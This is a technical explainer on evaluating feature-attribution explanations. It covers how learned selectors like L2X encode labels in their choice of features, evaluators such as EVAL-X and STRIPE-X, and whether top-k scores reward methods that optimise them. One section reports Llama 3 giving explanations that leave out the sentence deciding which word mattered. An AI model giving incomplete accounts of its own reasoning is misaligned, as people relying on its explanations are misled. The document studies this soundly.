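A network trained on masked inputs learns to handle them, but if all the masks come from one selector, it can also learn to predict the label from which features were selected. L2X trains its selector together with a second network, the predictor, which sees only the selected features. When *Have We Learned to Explain?* tested L2X on handwritten digits with a limit of one pixel per image, the predictor still identified the digit correctly 96.0 per cent of the time. The grey value of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits that well. The selector had identified the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the pixel's position.

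Encoding occurs when the choice of features reveals information about the label beyond what the values of those features reveal. If the predictor was trained with the selector, encoding makes its accuracy useless as evidence that the selected pixels mattered. Post-hoc accuracy uses the original classifier, which was never trained with the selector, so this form of encoding doesn't automatically work there, although other forms do.

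### A code made of positions

Suppose the selector marks one corner pixel for every image of a 3 and the pixel next to it for every image of an 8. The predictor can then ignore the pixels' values and learn a short table from positions to digits. Nothing in the joint training discourages this. Selector and predictor together maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda R(s)\bigr]$$

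where $s$ is the selection, $m(x,s)$ is the input with everything else masked, and $R(s)$ is a charge that grows with the number of selected features. L2X has a fixed k in place of the charge.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* proves that a code of this kind is the best solution when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. The optimum then selects at most one feature per input. The proof relies on counting the messages that a selection can convey. Naming one of $K$ classes takes $\log_2 K$ bits, or 3.3 bits for ten digits. Choosing one of 784 pixels can convey up to 9.6 bits, so one pixel is enough. Selecting more pixels increases the penalty without improving the prediction.

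A method can still encode the answer in its selection when labels are noisy, because each possible selection can stand for a list of label probabilities, such as "70 per cent a 3, 30 per cent an 8". The choice of one pixel from a 784-pixel image can distinguish 784 such lists, and the choice of two can distinguish 306,936. Choosing ten words from a film review can distinguish far more.

The lemma assumes that the mask token never occurs as a real value, so the predictor can tell which features are visible. If masked pixels are filled with black, only pixels that aren't already black can carry a code. The lemma also describes the optimum, which training may not reach. On the digits, INVASE, a learned selector that decides how many features to keep for each input, mostly chose the same pixels regardless of the digit. *Have We Learned to Explain?* attributes this to poor optimisation.

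### An evaluator trained on random masks

To detect encoding, *Have We Learned to Explain?* introduces an evaluator model called EVAL-X. It learns to predict the label from masked inputs, as L2X's predictor does, but a coin flip decides whether each feature stays visible:

$$\max_{\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\bigl[\log q_{\text{eval}}(y \mid m(x,r);\eta)\bigr], \qquad r_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)$$

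The masks $r$ are independent of the image, so the positions of the visible pixels carry no information about the digit during training. The optimal evaluator therefore outputs the true probability of each label given the visible values. If it later receives a selection that encodes the label in pixel positions, it has not learned to decode that label.

REAL-X is a new selector based on the same idea. Its predictor also trains on coin-flip masks, and the selector then learns to choose a small set of features from which this predictor does well. As a control, the paper includes BASE-X, which is optimised the same way but trains its predictor on the selector's own masks. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the true labels for the digits and a set of chest X-rays.

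| Method | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 | 75.0 | 70.3 |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 | 74.3 | 52.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 | 74.3 | 51.7 |
| Whole image | 97.8 | | 78.0 | |

L2X has the highest accuracy on digits with its own predictor and the lowest with EVAL-X, 11.4 per cent, which is what a model would get by always answering "1", the most common digit in the test set. The 30-point gap between REAL-X and BASE-X is the best evidence that joint training is the cause, because the two differ mainly in how their predictors are trained.

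The setup makes the contrast starker than it might be in an ordinary benchmark. For each method, the researchers chose the setting that selected the fewest features while keeping the method's own predictor within five points of the whole-image model. The methods were therefore not all compared at the same k. A method that encodes the answer well in its selection passes this rule with almost no pixels, which is how L2X ended up with k = 1 from a range that went up to 200. REAL-X also has an advantage because its selector trains against a model built almost exactly like the evaluator.

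The 5,600 X-ray images came from a public collection. About half showed cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and the rest were normal. Doctors diagnose the condition from the width of the heart relative to the chest, so a good selection should include the edges of both. With 300 test images, the three jointly trained methods' EVAL-X scores of 52 to 54 per cent are indistinguishable from guessing, while REAL-X's score of 70.3 per cent is clearly better than guessing.

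Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections for 50 of the X-rays, shown in random order, by whether they gave enough information for the diagnosis. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X, where 1 is best. This ranking measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, but it agrees with EVAL-X that REAL-X is best. EVAL-X differs in putting L2X slightly ahead of BASE-X and INVASE.

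### The masks that never occur in training

The coin flips used to train EVAL-X produce a narrow range of masks, although the model is supposed to handle any selection. With 784 pixels, the number left visible averages 392, with a standard deviation of 14. If EVAL-X were trained for 500 passes over the 60,000 digit images, like the other models in the study, it would use 30 million masks, and the sparsest would show about 315 pixels. The chance that a given mask shows exactly one pixel is about $10^{-233}$.

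Larger units help less than one might expect, because masks with few visible units can still be very rare in training. If an evaluator were trained on coin-flip masks over the 49 patches of the original L2X experiment, only about one mask in 2.7 billion would have exactly four visible patches.

So when EVAL-X receives only a few pixels, it is extrapolating, and its output may be far from the true label probabilities. EVAL-X was meant to solve the problem of a model receiving inputs unlike its training data, but a milder form of that problem remains. This hardly matters for L2X's single pixel, because even an accurate evaluator could not get 96 per cent from the value of one pixel. It matters more in comparisons between serious methods, where a selection with more pixels may do better partly because it looks more like the training masks.

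*Have We Learned to Explain?* checks EVAL-X against a more reliable standard. On three synthetic datasets with 11 features, the researchers trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible feature subsets and compared the results with EVAL-X's. They used AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. EVAL-X's AUROC was at most 0.027 below that of the separate models, and the gap was usually less than 0.006. The four methods ranked in the same order under both, apart from one swap between L2X and INVASE.

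With 11 features, though, every subset comes up equally often. Over 1,000 passes through 10,000 examples, each subset appears about 4,900 times, including every single-feature subset. The check shows that one network can replace 2,048 separate ones when it has trained on every subset, but not how well it does on subsets it hasn't seen in training, which is the situation with images and long texts. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) makes a related criticism of REAL-X, that its predictor has to be good on arbitrary subsets, whose number grows exponentially with the number of features.

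A simple improvement would be to first draw the number of visible features, then choose that many at random, so that small selections are as common as large ones. Hase and colleagues partly achieve this by training on text with as little as 5 per cent of the words visible.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) shows that an inaccurate evaluator can give a perfect score to a selection of noise. In the paper's example, the label depends on two bits, and two other features are noise. Suppose the evaluator has wrongly learned to answer "1" with certainty when it receives only the first noise feature and "0" when it receives only the second. A selector then gets the perfect score by computing the label and showing the matching noise feature.

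### Ten words chosen by frequency

Hsia and colleagues tested whether a crude selection could score well on EVAL-X, using the film reviews in ERASER. They counted how often each word occurs in positive and in negative training reviews. For a new review, they took only the predicted label from the classifier and selected the words with the highest ratio of frequency under that label to frequency under the other.

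| Words selected | EVAL-X accuracy, % | Spread over five evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 77.6 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 83.7 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 89.4 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 91.7 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 0.2 |

The classifier was right on 92.5 per cent of full reviews. *Have We Learned to Explain?* treats a sharp drop under EVAL-X as the sign of encoding but does not say how large the drop must be, so Hsia and colleagues set the limit at 10 per cent. Selections of ten words narrowly pass, though with a spread of 5.4 points, some evaluators would have flagged them as encoding. Selections of 20 or more words pass clearly. The spread shrinks as more words are shown, as one would expect if the evaluators' outputs on very sparse reviews depended on their random seeds.

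Someone who has the evaluator's weights can do even better by searching each review for one word that makes the evaluator output the desired label. The evaluator's accuracy then equals the classifier's. For the case where the weights are unavailable, Hsia and colleagues trained four evaluators and searched for words on which the four agreed. With 100 words chosen this way, the real evaluator reached 91.0 per cent accuracy.

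EVAL-X measures how well the visible words predict the true label. The frequency-based selections are decent by that standard, because a word such as "superb" is evidence of a positive review. But the selections would be identical for any two classifiers that gave the review the same label, even if one relied on adjectives and the other on the names of actors. A high EVAL-X score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness.

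### Encoding as a conditional dependence

The frequency-based selections also show why encoding is hard to define, because both the selected word and the fact that the method chose it are informative. Some negative reviews contain "superb", perhaps about a single actor, so a reader who knows only that the word occurs in a review can be fairly confident, but not certain, that the review is positive. If the reader also knows that the method picked "superb" to support the predicted label, they can be certain that the classifier predicted positive.

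Puli and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let $v$ be a set of features, $x_v$ their values, and $E_v$ an indicator that equals 1 when the method selects exactly $v$. A method encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability, the label still depends on $E_v$ when the values are known. In that case,

$$q(y \mid x_v,\, E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v)$$

The left side is the label's distribution given the visible values and the choice of features, and the right side is its distribution given the visible values alone. A method can't encode the answer in its choice if it always picks the same features, or if the visible values fully account for the choice.

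The definition covers three patterns. In position-based encoding, the location of the selected feature indicates the answer, as with L2X's single pixel. In prediction-based encoding, the method predicts the label from the full input and then selects whichever feature best supports it. For a review that says "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", it might select "terrible", which suggests a negative review more strongly than "not great" but describes the day. In marginal encoding, one feature determines which other feature matters, and the method selects only the second. For example, a blood test for heart injury might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray predicts a patient's survival. A selection that contains only the scan doesn't show that the blood test made it relevant.

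### Three bits

Puli and colleagues analyse marginal encoding with three independent random bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 when $c = 1$, and $b$ with probability 0.9 when $c = 0$. The method selects $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, but never selects $c$.

Suppose the method selects $a$, which has value 1. Someone who knows only that $a = 1$ has to allow for both values of $c$. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 if $c = 1$, and with probability 0.5 if $c = 0$, because $a$ is then irrelevant. The average is 0.7. Someone who also knows that the method chose $a$ can infer that $c = 1$, which raises the probability to 0.9, and this increase is due to encoding.

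An exact evaluator uses only the value and gives the likelier label a probability of 0.7. That label is correct nine times out of ten, so the expected log-likelihood is

$$0.9\ln 0.7 + 0.1\ln 0.3 \approx -0.44$$

Always selecting $c$ gives $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, since $c$ alone says nothing about the label. The encoding selection wins.

We can do the same calculation for post-hoc accuracy and sufficiency. We assume the classifier outputs the exact label probabilities given whichever bits are visible, so masking adds no error of its own.

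| Selection | Bits shown | Encodes? | Post-hoc accuracy | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Expected log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ if $c=1$, otherwise $b$ | 1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.44 |
| always $a$ | 1 | no | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.61 |
| always $c$ | 1 | no | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.69 |
| $c$, plus $a$ or $b$ as $c$ requires | 2 | no | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.33 |

If a method can select only one bit, the encoding selection does best on every score, and its post-hoc accuracy is perfect. If it can select two bits, it can also show $c$. The visible values then explain the choice, and the expected log-likelihood equals that of the full input. Encoding scores best under the one-bit limit because the limit rules out the only selections that are complete and also show why they were made. Top-k benchmarks impose such a limit by design.

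The winning selection can be defended as an attribution. When $c = 1$, the label follows $a$, so someone who may name only one bit could reasonably name $a$. Puli and colleagues object that a user can't make sense of a series of such explanations. Suppose $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. If $c$ changes from 0 to 1, the explanation changes from "$b = 1$" to "$a = 0$" and the likely label flips, even though $a$ and $b$, the only bits the user ever sees, haven't changed.

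### How far the fault reaches post-hoc accuracy

A private code between selector and predictor doesn't improve post-hoc accuracy, because the original classifier never learned that a corner pixel means "3". With one visible pixel and 783 black ones, the classifier would receive nearly the same image every time and would probably give the same label nearly every time, so post-hoc accuracy would be poor. A private code therefore can't explain L2X's published post-hoc accuracy of 0.958 on 3s and 8s.

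Prediction-based and marginal encoding work without a private code. They select features whose ordinary meaning leads any competent classifier to the right label. The three-bit table is an example, and so is the review where "terrible" described the day. A classifier that receives only "terrible" will predict "negative", which counts as a success in post-hoc accuracy.

A method can encode the answer in its selection without joint training. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, point out that LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, a gradient method for image networks, all compute an attribution for one chosen class. Features that count against that class get low scores, so a top-k selection leaves them out. In their illustration, a patient has a 55 per cent chance of readmission based on a hospital discharge note. Leaving out "denies" from "pt denies chest pain"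 could raise the apparent chance to 80 per cent.

The effect of this encoding depends on whether the method explains the true label or the predicted one. If it explains the true label, Jethani and colleagues prove that the selected features can predict that label better on average than the full input does, which should be impossible without a leak. They also observed this with popular methods on clinical data. If the method explains the predicted label, as in most top-k benchmarks, it can't leak the true label on average because it doesn't use that label, but it can still make the prediction look more certain than it is.

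Such a rise in confidence doesn't affect post-hoc accuracy, but it improves the sufficiency score, as it did when the invented film review lost only the word "dull". Vo and colleagues found that ten words chosen from almost any film review can produce either label, so a method has plenty of room to select only words that favor one label.

Jethani and colleagues recommend attributions that keep the whole distribution of labels close to that for the full input, so that a prediction of 55 per cent stays near 55 per cent. They prove that when a method has no access to the true label, such an attribution also gets the best possible score, averaged over all values of k, from an exact evaluator. L2X has a similar target, but it trains its predictor alongside its selector, so the two can meet that target by encoding the answer in the choice of features.

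### Why retraining does not expose encoding

In the three-bit example, ROAR removes $a$ when $c = 1$ and retrains on $b$ and $c$. Because $b$ is irrelevant when $c = 1$ and $c$ alone doesn't predict the label, the new model does no better than chance, which is the best result an attribution can get from ROAR. The test can't detect that the selection left out $c$, because removing either of two features that work together is enough to destroy the information.

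Puli and colleagues prove the same for FRESH, which they describe as deleting the selected features instead of masking them. Retraining on the same selection is no safer, because *Have We Learned to Explain?* notes that a new model trained on the selector's masks can learn the code just as the original predictor did.

Puli and colleagues define two standards for detecting encoding. A score is a weak detector if no encoding selection can reach its maximum. It is a strong detector if every selection without encoding scores higher than every selection with it. ROAR and FRESH meet neither standard. EVAL-X is a weak detector because its maximum requires the visible values to predict the label as well as the full input does, so the choice of which values to show can't add any information about the label. But it isn't a strong detector, as the three-bit example shows.

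Even the weak guarantee holds only if the evaluator outputs exact probabilities and the score is the log-likelihood. *Have We Learned to Explain?* and Hsia and colleagues instead report accuracy and AUROC. In the three-bit example, an exact evaluator predicts the correct label 90 per cent of the time from either the encoding selection or all three bits, so accuracy can't distinguish them. In simulations with two similar datasets, Puli and colleagues found that several encoding selections matched the best possible accuracy and AUROC. Post-hoc accuracy also depends only on labels, so it has the same limitation.

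### A score with a penalty for encoding

STRIPE-X, the remedy that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X log-likelihood:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v)\bigr]$$

The term $I(E_v; y \mid x_v)$ is the mutual information between the label and whether the method selects $v$, given the visible values $x_v$. It is zero when there is no encoding. It can be estimated by training another network to predict whether the method would select $v$, once from the visible values alone and once from the values and the label. If the label improves the prediction, the selection and the label are linked.

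In the three-bit example, the penalty term for the encoding selection is about 0.10. With $\alpha = 20$, the value used in all of the paper's experiments, the encoding selection's score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5, while the constant selections stay at −0.61 and −0.69. Any $\alpha$ above about 2.5 would put the encoding selection last.

A selection without encoding can't score below the negative entropy of the label, which is −0.69 for two equally common labels, because at worst the visible values give no information about the label. A lower score is a sign of encoding if the estimates are accurate.

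Puli and colleagues tested this on images made of four patches, two coloured and two each showing a photograph of a cat or dog. The colour determines whether the label comes from the upper or the lower photograph.

| Selection | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant photograph | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photograph | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position-based encoding | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
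| Prediction-based encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Marginal encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

Higher is better in all three columns. ROAR rates two of the encoding selections as highly as the ideal one. EVAL-X puts the ideal selection first but ranks two encoding selections above the constant one. Only STRIPE-X puts all three encoding selections at the bottom.

They also ran REAL-X on these images, allowing it one patch, and its selection matched the marginal encoding on every image. REAL-X trains its predictor separately from its selector, which prevents the two from developing a private code, but the selector can still use the colour to choose a photograph and then leave the colour out of its selection.

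The penalty has drawbacks. A large $\alpha$ multiplies estimation errors as well as real encoding, so an error of 0.02 in the mutual information moves the score by 0.4. The strong-detection standard is also severe, because it requires a useful selection with slight encoding to rank below one that always shows the same irrelevant feature. Finally, the second network needs many examples of each selection. This is feasible with four patches, but when a method selects ten words out of 400, almost every review has a different selection. STRIPE-X would need a way to group similar selections before it could replace post-hoc accuracy on film reviews.

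### Selections written by a language model

Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to explanations from the language model Llama 3. They generated 10,000 short reviews from a template in which one adjective describes the writer's day and another the film. A second sentence either ends the review or reads "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". This sentence serves as $c$ because it determines which adjective applies to the film.

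The prompt asked Llama 3 for a review's sentiment and the words behind that sentiment, as few as possible but including every word it had looked at. For "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." it selected only "hollow". When the second sentence reversed the adjectives, it selected "resplendent". On more than 70 per cent of the reviews, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

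For the five most common selections, which covered 8,136 reviews, the EVAL-X log-likelihood was −0.50 and the estimated mutual information was 0.114. STRIPE-X was therefore −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69, while the EVAL-X score was above that threshold and would not have detected a problem on its own.

The request for as few words as possible probably contributed, since it works like a small k. The reviews are also artificial, and the test covers only one model and one prompt. But the omission is easy to confirm by reading the selections, so the finding doesn't depend on STRIPE-X's accuracy. A person who relied on these explanations would conclude that the second sentence didn't matter.

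### Selectors that cannot leak

Ellinson and colleagues try to prevent encoding during training. They keep the joint training but change how hidden features are filled in. Their example is a café whose profit depends on different drinks in warm and cold weather. A jointly trained selector can hide the temperature only on warm days, and the predictor learns that a missing temperature means "warm". They prove that this encoding lowers the training loss whenever a feature matters only through the range it falls in, for any number of classes. If training finds this solution for the most common range, the selector hides the temperature at least as often as that range occurs.

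Their method, Hide&Seek, replaces each unselected value with one drawn at random from the data, so there is no visible gap to read. Instead of a hard choice, it mixes the real value $x_j$ with the random one $\hat x_j$:

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\,\hat x_j$$

The weight $m_j$ lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the attribution. Because the formula is smooth, ordinary gradient descent can train the selector and predictor together. A full guarantee would require replacement values that fit the selected ones, and such replacements are hard to generate. In tests with synthetic data, where the right features are known, the simpler random values were enough to stop the omissions that affected L2X and INVASE.

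Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as a method that avoids leakage. It does avoid the gap-reading they study, but Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, found that it leaks under a stricter definition. They require the probability of a selection to depend only on the values of the selected features.

For a problem with ten bits, they computed the lowest prediction error that any selector meeting this requirement could reach for each average number of selected bits. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a network for tabular data with built-in feature selection, all had errors below this limit, which only leakage can explain. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two bits, although the label was the squared sum of five products of two bits each.

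Oosterhuis and colleagues' own method, SUWR, reveals features step by step. At each step it decides what to reveal next, or whether to stop, using only the values already visible, and it never hides a feature again, so its selection can't leak a hidden value. On images of digits and clothing, SUWR predicted the label more accurately than REAL-X from the same number of pixels or patches, so ruling out leakage didn't make its predictions worse. But SUWR has to choose its first feature before seeing any values. They prove that if k is 1 and every combination of feature values can occur, a selector without leakage must ignore the input.

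This makes the strict requirement a poor pass/fail test for attribution methods. LIME, integrated gradients and occlusion all use the whole input, so whether "wonderful" makes the top two depends on the other words in the review. Nearly every top-k selection leaks in this sense. It is more useful for a benchmark to measure how much the selection reveals about the label beyond what the visible words already reveal, which STRIPE-X's penalty is meant to estimate.

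## Do top-k scores favour methods that optimise them?

Methods can raise their top-k scores by optimising them openly, as well as by covertly encoding the answer in their selections. L2X is trained on an objective close to post-hoc accuracy, and newer methods search or train directly for the best comprehensiveness, insertion or deletion score. This gives them an advantage over SHAP, LIME and gradients, which have other goals and produce rankings that are cut at k only for the benchmark. A higher score may therefore reflect a better explanation or only a better fit to the score. Testing methods on scores they did not optimise helps to tell which, and so far the results look fairly good for short texts and mixed for photographs.

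### Three words, two of them duplicates

L2X learns to choose words that are informative together, whereas the ten words that SHAP, LIME or gradients rank highest may all repeat the same evidence.

Suppose an invented review has three words, A, A′ and B, where A and A′ are duplicates.

| Visible words | Confidence |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| A, A′ or both | 0.80 |
| B alone | 0.60 |
| B and at least one of A, A′ | 0.95 |

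Three words can be added in six orders. A adds 0.30 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.35 in the one order where only B precedes it, and nothing in the three orders where A′ precedes it. Its Shapley value is 0.95/6, or about 0.158, and A′ has the same value. B adds 0.10 in the two orders where it comes first and 0.15 in the other four, so its Shapley value is 0.80/6, or about 0.133.

With k = 2, SHAP therefore selects A and A′, and the confidence is 0.80. A selector trained to find the best pair picks A and B and gets 0.95, exactly the confidence on the full review. At k = 1 both methods can pick A, and at k = 3 both show everything, so they tie. (Post-hoc accuracy would show no difference at k = 2 either, because the label is the same at 0.80 and 0.95.)

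Deleting the chosen pair reverses the result. Deleting A and A′ leaves only B and lowers the confidence by 0.35. Deleting A and B lowers it by 0.15, to 0.80, because the duplicate A′ remains. The table also includes occlusion, which ranks B first because removing either duplicate alone doesn't change the confidence. The last column is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over k from 0 to 3.

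| Ranking | Keep 1 | Keep 2 | Drop from deleting 1 | Drop from deleting 2 | Averaged difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A′, B (SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.0125 |
| A, B, A′ (selector) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B, A, A′ (occlusion) | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.0125 |

None of the three rankings is a mistake. Shapley values measure how much each word contributes on average, so words that contribute equally get equal credit. The selector finds two words that are enough to reproduce the output, and a second copy of A doesn't help with that. A reader who sees only "A and B" may wrongly conclude that A′ had no influence. SHAP's three similar values, however, don't show that A and A′ are interchangeable. Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements between scores come from different interpretations of what an explanation claims, so choosing a score also means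 choosing a claim to test.

LIME's ranking of the words depends on how it weights the eight versions of the review. If its linear model gives them all equal weight, the coefficients are 0.1625 for each duplicate and 0.1375 for B, so the duplicates rank above B, as they do with SHAP. If it gives nearly all the weight to versions with at most one word missing, the coefficients approach the occlusion scores and B ranks first.

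### Why one ranking can't be best at every k

A selector retrained for each k has a further advantage, because the best set for one k need not contain the best set for a smaller k. In the example, the best single word to delete is B, but the best pair is A and A′. A ranking's top two always include its top one, so no ranking can give the best set for both k = 1 and k = 2.

Jethani and colleagues give a similar example where features are kept. Two features predict the label perfectly together but poorly on their own, and a third predicts it almost perfectly alone. The best selection is the third feature at k = 1 and the other two at k = 2. For this reason, they warn against calling the top k features of an attribution the "most predictive" ones.

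Papers that introduce learned selectors mostly report that these selectors outperform other methods, and the mismatch between sets and rankings can't fully explain this. AIM gives every word its own weight, as LIME does, but it did far better than L2X on film reviews. Part of its advantage must come from elsewhere, perhaps from learning on many reviews or from training on heavily masked inputs like those in the benchmark.

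### Searching for the ranking with the best score

Zhou and Shah treat finding an explanation as optimising the score itself. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can be computed from the input, the attribution and the classifier, and anyone who explains a prediction has all three. They can therefore search for the attribution with the best score and use it as the explanation. Zhou and Shah call scores that allow this search solvable.

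For two published scores the solution already exists. One score checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the label. The other is the rank correlation between the attributions and the drops in confidence from removing each word alone. Occlusion uses those very drops as its attributions, so its correlation is always 1. Its top word is also the one whose removal lowers the confidence most, and with two classes no other single removal can change the label if that one doesn't. (With three or more classes this can fail, since a smaller drop may lift a rival class into first place.)

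Comprehensiveness and sufficiency need a real search. Zhou and Shah subtract averaged sufficiency from averaged comprehensiveness, and the confidence on the full input cancels out:

$$\Delta = \overline{\text{comp}} - \overline{\text{suff}} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x_{S_l}) - f(x_{\setminus S_l})\bigr]$$

This is the average gap between the insertion curve and the deletion curve. The terms for $l = 0$ and $l = L$ cancel, so the maximum for a 19-word sentence is 18/20, or 0.90. Random rankings score zero on average because the kept words and the remaining words are both random sets, and each set size occurs equally often in both.

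A sentence of 19 words has about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ rankings, too many to try them all. But each term of the sum depends only on which words are in the top $l$, so an unfinished ranking has a partial score. Beam search keeps a shortlist of unfinished rankings, adds each remaining word in turn to each of them, and keeps the rankings with the best partial scores as the new shortlist. It repeats this until every word has a place.

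In the three-word example, the search picks A first because its gap (0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15) is higher than B's (0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20). A′ comes second because adding it to A gives a gap of 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, while adding B gives 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. This is the same ranking as SHAP's, so optimising this score doesn't favour the selector's pair of words.

Zhou and Shah ran the search with a shortlist of 100 on film-review sentences averaging 19 words. The classifier was RoBERTa, a variant of BERT.

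| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search scores best on both parts and on the difference. It took 4.37 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME's 4.75. With a shortlist of one, it took 0.38 seconds and still reached 0.697.

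LIME comes surprisingly close to the methods that optimise the top-k score, although it does not optimise it. One likely reason is that LIME also learns from the classifier's outputs on sentences with missing words, the kind of input used to compute the score.

### Did the search overfit?

Zhou and Shah tested for two ways a search can overfit. It can overfit to the score's formula, so that its ranking does badly on other reasonable scores, or to oddities of the classifier, such as a partial sentence on which removing a harmless word happens to change the output.

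They first computed four scores that the search had not optimised.

| Method | Label changed by removing top word | Share of words removed before label changes | Correlation with single-word drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 |
| Occlusion | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 |
| Random | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 |

Higher is better in the first and third columns, and lower is better in the second. The fourth score, not in the table, measures how steadily the confidence rises as words return from least to most important. Random rankings scored best on it. A good ranking puts words that count against the prediction last, so they return first and push the confidence down before it rises. Zhou and Shah reasonably conclude that this score is faulty.

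The search still does well on the other three scores, but it no longer has a clear lead. It beats LIME only on the share of words removed, the score most like comprehensiveness. All of these scores are also computed by deleting words from the same sentences and running the same classifier, so they would miss many of the same problems.

The next test added random noise to the positions in each ranking. If a word's high position depended on one peculiar partial sentence, a few swaps should have lowered the score sharply. The search's comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than the other methods' did, but it was still the best even when the noise reordered many words. Zhou and Shah take this as a sign that the search overfits slightly at most.

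They also compared attributions with people's ratings of how positive or negative each word is. LIME agreed best with the ratings and the search came second. They state that this comparison assumes the classifier uses the words that people would use.

Finally, Zhou and Shah randomised the labels, inserted sentences that revealed the new labels, and retrained the classifier. When only one class had inserted sentences, the search ranked 92 per cent of the inserted words at the top, compared with 84 per cent for LIME. When both classes had them, the figures fell to 67 per cent for the search and 72 per cent for LIME. Zhou and Shah explain that deleting an inserted sentence in this case does not recreate an input of the other class, so the score gives the search less guidance.

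### The case for the search, and Goodhart's law

Zhou and Shah recommend the search as an everyday explanation method and released a program for text, images and tables. Researchers who believe that comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure quality have no good reason to prefer a method that scores lower and takes longer. One practical limit is that the search produces only a ranking, so it can't show whether the top word mattered slightly more than the next one or ten times as much.

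Conversely, any attribution method can be turned into a score by measuring how close other attributions are to its own. SHAP would win on a SHAP-based score, but this wouldn't show that its explanations are good. Zhou and Shah conclude that a definition of a good explanation and a test of one are the same thing used in two ways. They see the real evidence for an explanation method as a measurable benefit in use, such as finding a false correlation in a classifier.

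The main objection, which Hsia and colleagues raise against these scores, is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In their experiment with a wrapper that recognises masked inputs, LIME's comprehensiveness minus sufficiency on yes-or-no questions rose from 0.16 to 1.00, the highest value possible for a fixed selection, while LIME's explanations of ordinary inputs stayed the same. They argue that progress on a well-designed benchmark should bring at least some useful technical progress and that these scores do not meet this standard, but they do not give up on finding better ones.

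Their experiment changed the classifier, though, whereas Zhou and Shah's search changes only the ranking. The search can exploit only oddities that the classifier already has, so the objection is stronger for longer inputs and for classifiers that behave more strangely on fragments. The search has little room to find such oddities in a 19-word sentence compared with a photograph of 50,000 pixels.

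### When the method has seen the true label

Zhou and Shah contrast their scores with ordinary accuracy, which compares a classifier's predictions with labels that the classifier is not given. Some top-k scores, such as accuracy under EVAL-X, also use the true labels, so a method that uses those labels to choose features is using the same labels it is scored against.

Jethani and colleagues use a small example to prove that such a method can beat the full input. Let $x_1$ be uniform between 0 and 1, let $x_2$ always equal 0.5, and let the label be 1 with probability $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. The method shows only the feature with the larger value if the true label is 1, and only the one with the smaller value if it is 0.

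Take $x_1 = 0.2$, so that the label is 1 with probability 0.35. If the label turns out to be 1, the method shows $x_2$. This feature never varies and carries no information, so the evaluator gives label 1 a probability of 0.50. If the label is 0, the method shows $x_1$, and the evaluator correctly gives label 0 a probability of 0.65. The expected log-likelihoods are

$$\text{all features: } 0.35\ln 0.35 + 0.65\ln 0.65 \approx -0.65$$
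$$\text{one feature: } 0.35\ln 0.50 + 0.65\ln 0.65 \approx -0.52$$

One feature seems to predict better than two. The true label receives probability 0.50 when it is 1 and 0.65 when it is 0. These add up to 1.15, but they would add up to 1 if the forecast were made without knowing the label. Averaged over all values of $x_1$, the log-likelihood rises from −0.65 to −0.55.

Jethani and colleagues prove that no method that chooses features from the input alone can beat the full input on average, whatever the data. The features such a method selects are a processed version of the input, and by the data processing inequality, processing can't add information about the label.

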